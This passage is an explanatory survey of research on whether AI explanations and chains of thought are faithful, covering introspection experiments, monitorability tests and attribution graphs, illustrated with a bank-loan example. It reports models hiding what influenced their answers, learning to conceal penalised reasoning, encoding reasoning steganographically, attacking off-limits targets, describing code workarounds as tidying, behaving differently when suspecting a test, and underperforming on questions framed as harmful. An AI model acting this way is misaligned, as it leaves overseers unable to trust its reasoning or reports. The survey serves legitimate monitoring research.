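In one trial of a more direct approach, Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought", steered it with a vector for text in capital letters, and asked whether it detected anything. The model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

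Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the best layer and strength. He stresses that the models usually fail. Even in successful trials, the model may invent details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

In another experiment, closer to the question of why a model answered as it did, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he added a vector for bread to the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a faithful explanation should, but the report was false because Lindsey had written the word.

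In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models often detected that something was unusual without identifying the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Such a report could not provide the content of a decision node.

Singh and colleagues questioned whether the models detected an injection. In some trials, they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's basic result often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could choose "manipulated text" as an answer, they failed to distinguish these trials from those with an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to unusual input would explain the same results,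 but not that models cannot introspect.

Some newer results are more favorable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access to how they tend to respond, although success on one task does not readily carry over to others. A model could know how it tends to respond without being able to report the steps behind a particular answer.

### From reasons to predictions that people can check

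*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as a claim about behavior that an experiment can test, not as a description of the computation. In one example, a short program contains a function called randomNum(max, min). Misled by the names "max" and "min", Google's Gemma 3 27B said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b".

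They used thousands of such experiments to train models to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would alter their own behavior. The models' predictions improved on new cases, including cases from a different source. Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words had mixed results.

A bank could do the same by asking its model whether it would have granted a loan if the applicant's debts had been €13,000, then running the altered application to check. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the altered prompt doesn't need the model's prediction. An explanation in the model's own words would be more useful if it named a cause nobody had thought to test, such as the style of the cover letter. The bank would still have to change the letter and run the model again to find out whether the explanation was right.

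## Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike an explanation written afterward, reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help cause that answer, because the model reads the words it has already written before writing each new one. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. People first obtained one by asking a model to think step by step. Reasoning models now write one unprompted, because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and adjusts the weights to make such results more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches models to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes.

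Suppose the bank's model is given an application from someone who earns €34,000 and owes €17,000. It writes "Debts are 50% of income. The limit is 40%, so refuse" and then writes the letter. The model may have written these steps without using them, even though they look like the decision tree's trace, with inputs, content and an apparent effect.

### Three relations between the text and the answer

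The model may use the written text to reach its answer. In that case, it works out the 50%, writes it down and later reads it back, as a person does with scratch paper. If the text had contained 30% instead, the model would have granted the loan.

The text may instead accompany a computation that takes place in the model's activations. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, so it could compare income and debts while it writes remarks about responsible lending. The comparison would use the extra positions but wouldn't depend on what the remarks say. Davies and Bearman (2026) describe such text as scaffolding in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

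The text may instead rationalize an answer that was already fixed when the model finished reading the application, in which case the model would have refused the loan whatever it wrote next.

The same sentences could appear in all three cases, so reading them more carefully doesn't help. Researchers have to change the text and see what the model does:

| Relation | Ask for the answer at once | Replace the reasoning with as many dots | Change a figure in the reasoning |
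|---|---|---|---|
| The text carries the computation | Answer changes or gets worse | Answer changes or gets worse | Answer follows the new figure |
| The text accompanies a computation | Answer changes or gets worse | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| The text rationalizes a fixed answer | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |

A real model may lean toward refusal from the start and still reach a different answer because of a figure it writes. It may also correct the altered step, which gives 30% of €34,000 as €17,000. The answer then stays the same even though the model is using the text.

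Removing the reasoning can also give a different result from editing it. Suppose a model can add 47 and 35 without writing anything, but this time it writes "7 + 5 is 12, carry 1" and relies on that line. If a researcher removes the line, the model still answers 82, so the line seems to have had no effect. But if she changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" and the model answers 72, the model was using the line. Researchers had the same problem when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, because other heads took over.

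A text can also carry a computation in a form that people can't read, which is called steganography. For example, a model could store an intermediate result in its choice between "big" and "large". Davies and Bearman recommend testing for this by rewording the reasoning while preserving its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, it was relying on the exact wording in a way that an ordinary reader would miss. They argue that no single test covers rationalization, scaffolding and steganography, so if a developer reports only one overall faithfulness score, readers can't tell which of these faults the testing would have caught.

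### Editing steps and unlearning them

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) applied the early-answering, added-mistake, paraphrasing and filler tests to earlier models. The models' reliance on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, so the claim that a model's reasoning is faithful is too broad to be useful. The tests are also uneven. Zaman and Srivastava found that the filler test gave opposite results for Qwen and Gemma.

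Editing the text doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may still use information that has been deleted from its reasoning. For example, if it learned in training that lenders consider debts above 40% of income risky, it can apply that rule even after the sentence stating it is removed. Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore change the weights to make a model unlearn the content of a single step, then check whether its answer changes. A change suggests that the answer depended on that content, even if the model never needed to read it in the written reasoning.

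This seems better suited to general knowledge than to a figure from one application, which the model could read again. It can also damage the model's other abilities. If the model forgets the rule about debts and also gets worse at arithmetic, a changed answer proves little, so researchers have to check that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

Researchers call the two properties contextual and parametric faithfulness, after the model's context and its parameters, or weights. A model can have one without the other. It may depend on a rule in its weights while ignoring the sentence that states it, or follow a sentence that contradicts what is in its weights. Sun studies both properties in her thesis and includes a framework for checking how reliable the existing measures are.

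### Causes that the text leaves out

Suppose an edit shows that the bank's model really did use the step "Her income looks unstable". The model may have written that step because the informal style of the applicant's cover letter made "unstable" more likely than "steady". Each written step would then have caused the next, but the trace would omit the letter's influence. If the applicant relied on the trace, she would provide payslips when she should have rewritten her letter.

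To find omissions like this, researchers add something to the prompt that they know can sway the model, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) did this before reasoning models existed. In one experiment, the prompt contained worked examples in which the right choice was always "(A)". The models leaned toward "(A)" on the next question and wrote reasons that did not mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) gave reasoning models hints about the answer and found that they did not always mention the hints they used.

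The results of such an experiment need to be corrected for chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. For example, a model might answer 200 questions with and without a hint toward a wrong option. In 50 cases, it switches to the hinted option, and in 15 of those, or 30%, its reasoning mentions the hint. If the model also switches to that option in 10 cases when a researcher just repeats the question without a hint, only about 40 of the 50 switches are due to the hint. If all 15 mentions belong to those 40, the corrected rate is about 38%. When a hint changes few answers, there are few cases from which to calculate this rate. OpenAI treats results from its own tests of this kind as unreliable if fewer than 10% of the cases have a detectable effect.

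In those tests, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether the added material influenced the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two sets of tasks, even when their chains of thought were equally long. The two sets are Patient Opinion, which consists of health queries, and Destructive Actions. The added material shifted Astra's answers over many runs, but the reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of it, so a reader who saw only one chain of thought might have found nothing wrong with it.

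On the health queries, however, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning could have missed an admission in the answer. We can't assume that the private reasoning always discloses more than the answer.

Models may not behave this way when nobody is trying to mislead them, so Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary paired questions instead of using artificial hints. A bank could ask its model whether Ana is a safer borrower than Ben and, in a separate run, whether Ben is safer than Ana. If the model says yes both times, each with a sensible argument, at least one argument supports a wrong answer. If this happens repeatedly, the wording of the question is probably affecting the answer, though neither argument mentions it. We would have to edit the arguments to tell whether the model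 settled on "yes" first and then argued for it, or whether the wording influenced which facts it wrote down.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought should not be treated as an explanation of the model's decision without further evidence. They base this partly on the experiments showing that models leave out things that swayed them. They also argue that a transformer does many things at once at every layer, whereas a sentence presents one thing after another. For example, "John is giving the drink, so Mary receives it" is a good reason for GPT-2 small to choose "Mary", but it does not describe what the 26 heads involved compute. On this view, a chain of thought is at most a hypothesis about the computation, which researchers have to test by intervening.

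The main counterargument is that some reasoning is too long for a model to do internally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) bases this on the transformer's design, which requires long serial reasoning to pass through the written text. The model can't do serial steps in parallel because each one needs the result of the one before.

Attention reads only what lower layers have already computed, so a result can't move back down through the network. In a 32-layer model, the output of layer 32 can return to layer 1 only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A computation that involves no written tokens can therefore pass through at most 32 layers, however long the prompt is. Adding dots provides more positions for parallel computation but doesn't raise this limit, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed.

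Suppose a task needs 300 steps in sequence, and each layer of a 32-layer model can do one step. Nine passes through the model provide 288 steps and ten provide 320, so the model would have to write at least nine tokens that carry something forward before it gives its answer. The numbers are rough, since one layer may do more or less than one human-sized step, but beyond some length the model can't complete the task without using the text it writes for part of the computation.

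This is a good argument about long tasks, but the bank's decision is short. Dividing €17,000 by €34,000 and comparing the result with 40% takes very few serial steps, and a model may well do it without writing anything. Many of the decisions people most want to trace are similarly short, including loan refusals, job shortlists and verdicts on whether a post breaks the rules.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that the text carrying the computation is readable. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can store up to about 17 bits in its choice of one token, and nothing in the network's structure requires it to use those bits as an English reader would. Davies and Bearman mention a recent OpenAI report that printed excerpts of its agents' reasoning next to "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. A long text that carries every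 step can also leave out what set its direction at the start, as the cover letter did.

Barez and colleagues can accept all of this. The serial argument supports the claim that on hard tasks the text contains part of the computation. That is enough for someone monitoring a model for signs of trouble, who needs only some useful evidence, but not for an applicant who wants to know that the listed steps are the real ones and that nothing important is missing.

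### Models that write less down

The serial argument implies a limit without locating it, and the limit seems to be moving. When OpenAI prevented GPT-6 Astra from writing any reasoning, the set of tasks it could still do was "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models, including tasks where it had to give a number immediately, with no other text in which to work out the answer. OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. These tests suggest that the tasks the model can manage without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. OpenAI has no current plans to offer the model with its reasoning switched off, but a model that can manage without written reasoning has less need to use it even when it is available.

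OpenAI measured how informative the reasoning is by showing a monitor only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor looks for some property, such as a hint that changed the answer. Its score is the share of cases with the property that it detects, multiplied by the share of cases without the property that it correctly clears. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero.

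Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of text. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and more often wrote little or nothing. In three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. So Astra differs mainly in how much it writes down, and less in how well that text reflects the influences on its answer.

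Astra is also much better than earlier models at following instructions about its own reasoning text. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It wrote about sunlight and a ceramic mug and then answered correctly, so it clearly did not work out the answer in that text. However, the question only required the model to recall a name, and the example shows only that Astra can do this on request, which may not be how it usually behaves.

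OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. When a task required written reasoning, the reasoning still seemed to show up. This result is consistent with the serial argument for tasks above the limit, but a larger share of ordinary work now falls below it. Most of the evidence comes from the developer's own evaluations, and failing to find hidden reasoning doesn't rule it out.

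A change of design could move the limit further. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra is a "looped" transformer, which would pass activations through some of its layers several times before writing a token. Running a block of eight layers four times adds as much depth as 32 separate layers. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the reports, and it says it is quite confident that differences in architecture do not account for Astra's greater control over its text. Researchers have also built experimental models that reason in their activations, without words. The argument that long reasoning has to pass through text would not hold for such a model.

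Other developers describe smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still finds its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about Mythos, its most powerful class of models, and reported that Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its reasoning text than an earlier preview had.

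Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both versions were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. This finding is not evidence for or against the serial argument, because it concerns what the models express rather than how much they can work out without writing it down.

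### What training does to the reasoning text

A developer who rewards a model for good reasoning as well as good answers can grade only the words of that reasoning, and the model can change those words without changing what it does.

Suppose a bank trains a model to match its past decisions. The model gets 90% of them right if it uses the applicant's postcode and 85% if it doesn't. To discourage discrimination, the bank deducts 10 points whenever the reasoning mentions a postcode:

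- If the model uses the postcode and mentions it, it scores 90 − 10 = 80.
- If it stops using the postcode, it scores 85.
- If it uses the postcode and doesn't mention it, it scores 90.

Training pushes the model toward the highest score, so penalizing it for mentioning the postcode can teach it to keep using the postcode without mentioning it. The bank most wanted to avoid this outcome, because an auditor can no longer find the postcode in the text. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing certain content in the reasoning likewise gives a model an incentive to hide bad intentions while continuing more serious misbehavior.

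Leaving the text ungraded avoids this pressure, but it may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training did not involve significant direct grading of its reasoning. Even so, the model gained more control over the text during reinforcement learning and became better at working without it. OpenAI doesn't yet know why. It is looking for training methods that encourage informative reasoning without teaching concealment, and for ways to monitor activations as well as text. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI accepts that auditors will need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

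So faithfulness can change between versions of a model even if nobody intends it. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from several faithfulness tests, run before and after this stage of training, with every major release. They found that none of the three leading American developers reports the full set. Anthropic comes closer than some, since its recent system cards include a score for unfaithful thinking. Those scores consistently show some unfaithful thinking, though less in Anthropic's more powerful models.

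### What a reader can infer from a step

If the reasoning contains the step "Debts are 50% of income", the applicant can check whether the figure is correct and whether it supports a refusal under the bank's rules. Both checks are useful whether or not the model used the step. To find out whether it did, someone has to change the figure, run the model again from that point, and see whether the decision changes.

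Without that test, even a relevant step right before an action is poor evidence of what caused the action. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which some targets were off limits. In a subset of runs, the model always considered these limits in its reasoning but still often attacked off-limits targets. Someone who read only that part of the reasoning could easily have predicted that the model would stay within the limits.

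A step may also describe something the model tried and dropped. Monitors wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, partly because its reasoning contained hacks that it later reversed. In the same tasks, Astra's reasoning often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol's more openly described getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. The effect on a trace is like that of the mislabeled debts column in the bank's tree.

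Comparing runs can show whether a written thought made a difference overall. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. But suspicion of being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra might have behaved well only because it suspected a test. When OpenAI left out the runs in which either model had written such a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags, so written suspicion doesn't explain the difference. A model can also be aware of a test without writing that it is, and researchers try to detect this awareness from the model's activations.

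How much a missing step tells a reader depends on how often the model would have written it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the postcode influenced a refusal. When it does, the model mentions it 40% of the time, and it never mentions it otherwise. If the text is silent, the chance becomes

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 0.20

If the reasoning doesn't mention the postcode, her suspicion that the model used it falls from 30% to 20%. If a newer model writes shorter texts and mentions the postcode only 10% of the time when it uses it, her suspicion falls only to 28%, so reading the text is hardly worthwhile. She can learn more from a missing step when the task is too long for the model to do without writing. If a model produced a 40-page proof after two lines of reasoning, she would have good reason to ask where it did the rest of the work, though much of that work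 may be in the proof itself.

The applicant may not see the original text. Developers have reasons to keep it private, because competitors could train models on it and it sometimes includes dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to the raw text only to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders. If the bank shows her a summary, she also has to trust that the person or model that wrote it kept the step that mattered.

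## Tracing the computation as a graph

When a model refuses a loan without first writing any reasoning, the steps that led to the refusal exist only in its activations. An attribution graph traces those steps for one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and each link has a number that measures how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

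### Replacing the MLPs with readable parts

Single neurons are hard to label, so the researchers train a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to read. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and each row of the encoder matrix W_enc is the pattern that one feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The result, a(ℓ), lists the activations of that layer's features.

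A feature can contribute to the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k → ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ

The decoder matrix W_dec(k → ℓ) holds the vectors that the features of layer k add at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the real MLP output there. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, along with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million. On average, 88 and 235 of these features, respectively, are active at each token.

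The researchers replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. They tested it on texts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For the 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder had the same most probable token as the original in 50% of cases. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained its own transcoders by largely the same method and reports 59% token accuracy for its best one. A replacement that often predicts a different token can't explain the original's prediction, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study.

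### Building the graph for one prompt

They run the original model on the prompt and record how far each MLP's real output differs from the imitation, then add these differences back as error terms. They also freeze the attention shares and the denominators that rescale the model's activations at their values from the original run. The error terms guarantee that the corrected version produces exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the output by the same steps.

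With these parts frozen, one feature affects the input of another only through additions and fixed multiplications. The link from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The weight w combines what the source writes with what the target reads:

w(s → t) = Σ d(s, ℓ) · J(ℓ → t) · e(t), summed over layers ℓ from the source's to the one before the target's

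The source adds the vector d(s, ℓ) at layer ℓ, and the target responds to the pattern e(t). J describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry that vector to the target. The links into a target add up to its total input, which JumpReLU compares with the threshold.

Suppose the bank's model has a feature for "risky borrower" with a threshold of 1.0 and three links into it:

| Source feature | Activation | Weight | Link |
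|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Long employment | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Informal cover letter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The links add up to 1.1, so the feature is active. Without the debts the total would be 0.1, and without the informal letter it would be 0.7. The feature would be off in either case. Because the feature needed both, an applicant who read the links as shares of responsibility would be wrong to conclude that her debts mattered two and a half times as much as her letter. The links correctly describe how the total came about, but seeing what depended on a source still requires removing it.

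The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. To prune it, the researchers ignore the signs of the links and rescale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The three links in the example become 59%, 18% and 24% after rounding. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence and then drop the weakest links. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behavior.

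Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. A person then reads texts that activate each feature, labels it, and groups features that play the same role. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, and they call the process somewhat subjective.

### How a model completes an acronym

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with the single token "DAG". Three of its features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one node because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt. That node activates features for writing a D in the right place. In the same way, "Analytics" activates features for writing an A, and "Group" activates features for writing a G. These letter features activate others for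 the whole token "DAG", which raise its logit. Other features respond to being inside an acronym that has already begun with N.

To test the graph, the researchers went back to the original model, suppressed one group of features by reversing its sign, and ran the later layers. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for writing "DA", as the graph predicted.

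Part of this agreement is almost guaranteed, because the researchers also freeze attention during these tests, which fixes the effects of direct links. The tests are more informative about indirect effects, such as whether suppressing "Digital", which weakens the features for D, then weakens "DA" and changes the output. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features well below zero instead of just switching them off. They suspect this is because their interventions only partially capture the mechanisms.

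### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, but a model might have memorized a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital, and together they activate features for writing "Austin". The researchers labeled and grouped the features before they ran any interventions, with these results:

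| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | The model writes something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This replacement is the best evidence of the three because almost any damage to a network can make it lose a right answer, but damage would rarely make it produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. When they inserted places that were not U.S. states, they sometimes needed a larger activation to change the answer.

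The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. So the model works out the answer in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. A trace that reads "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would describe real steps but leave out the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these on almost every prompt they investigated.

### Adding 36 and 59

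The adding program described earlier carries a 1 from the units to the tens, but Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently. One group of its features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group works out the last digit. In this group, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for a sum that ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

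The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a table of sums. The model first needs features for such narrow combinations because it can't recognize "the sum is 5" in one step. A feature's total input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the other two must be above it too. A feature that responded to every sum of 5 would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

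When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. Its estimate of the size was mostly intact, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The results still support the idea that the model computes the size and the last digit by separate routes.

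The same 6-and-9 feature also responds in texts that contain no addition problem. One is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year, 1995. This is 1959 + 36, because the volumes count from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A label is more convincing when it also correctly predicts what happens in a text so different from the original sum.

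When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, but it didn't show this procedure. There could still be a carrying step in the parts of the computation that the graph doesn't explain, but the model's explanation left out the two routes that the interventions support. That explanation resembles the line about carrying that the table program printed after each sum.

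### Causes that a reader of the text would miss

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and added one for "green", the last word changed. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. When they repeated the line-break intervention on 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the intended word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the features.

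The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like" in the middle of the line. An explanation of "like" based only on the words before it would therefore leave out the influence of a word the model had not yet written.

In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said he had already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to get 4, and the graph showed features for dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When the problem used a square root that the model could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

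This is the rationalization described in the section on chains of thought, and here the researchers could trace where the number came from. But they had a good idea of what they would find, so the experiment provides little evidence about how easily an auditor who suspected nothing would discover such a case.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested a model trained by other researchers, who had also penalized it for mentioning what it was trained to exploit: known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias favored poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the biases that were active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. A graph could therefore reveal a cause that training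 has taught a model not to mention, like the postcode in the bank example.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe come from these successes, a selection they call biased. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Anthropic (2025) says graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. The company has released software for tracing open models, which lets outsiders check the method. A group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) has also published replications and extensions.

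The error terms leave the most obvious gaps. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal began. An auditor may have the same trouble with an unusual loan application, because the transcoder is likely to imitate the model badly on unusual text.

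Pruning the graph adds to the gaps, and smaller graphs leave out more. For one acronym prompt, the researchers measured how fully a graph accounts for the inputs to its important nodes. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 out of 1, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The larger graph would be hard to explain to an applicant, but the smaller one omits much of what determined the output.

The graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, someone has to notice that the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

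The transcoder can also merge steps that the model takes separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven steps of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version showed only features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer version also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other. If the model works that way, the cross-layer graph gets the steps wrong because it omits this interaction.

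To check the graphs more broadly, the researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Individual links are therefore more reliable than long chains of them. Even if a graph passes these tests, other graphs may fit equally well.

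### Why information moved from one word to another

Because the graph treats attention patterns as fixed, it also misses causes that act by changing where the attention heads attend. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly in this way in the acronym example, where the graph shows it having almost no influence. In the cosine example, the graph doesn't show why the model used the user's answer at all.

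A graph sometimes leaves out the whole explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the original graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. A head's attention to a position depends on a score, which is the match between a query and a key. If the residual stream at both positions consists of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

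score(q, k) = Σ a(i) · a(j) · [f(i) · W_QK · f(j)], summed over features i at position q and j at position k

The letter a again stands for a feature's activation, f is the vector that represents the feature, and W_QK combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. The full formula also has terms for errors and for constants in the model.

The researchers also needed to know which head carried each link. This is hard when the two features are several layers apart, because information can pass through several heads in sequence. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through any of a layer's 12 heads or skip them, so five layers allow 13⁵, or 371,293, combinations, before counting the positions in between. Kamath and colleagues therefore break down the residual stream into features at every layer, so that each link spans only one layer, but this means giving up the simple linear links through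 the MLPs.

With this method, they could explain the choice of "Sally" in two stages:

1. At the first "Sally", heads match features for a first name with features for a title before a name. They copy information from "Aunt", which marks Sally as an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", the last word of the prompt, other heads match features that look for the name of an aunt or uncle with the mark on the earlier "Sally". They copy "Sally" forward, and the model predicts it as the next word.

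When the researchers removed the mark from what the second group of heads could match, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads took over, as in GPT-2 small.

The researchers had expected the model to check the claim that a banana is yellow by recalling the color and comparing it with the one stated, but they found no clear evidence of this. One set of attention heads attends to "banana" when the stated color fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a feature for yellow with one for red in these heads' input changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". A trace guessed from how people answer would have been sensible but probably false.

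The method explains attention scores, but the share of attention a head gives a position also depends on the scores at all other positions, which someone still has to search by hand. Error terms also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the researchers found that heads attend to the option where features for "correct answer" are active, but they could not fully trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

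OpenMOSS is working on the same gap and has added attention nodes to the replacement model itself. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs with these nodes for the small open model Qwen 3 1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Attention tracing has also helped explain an unwanted behavior. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong answer.

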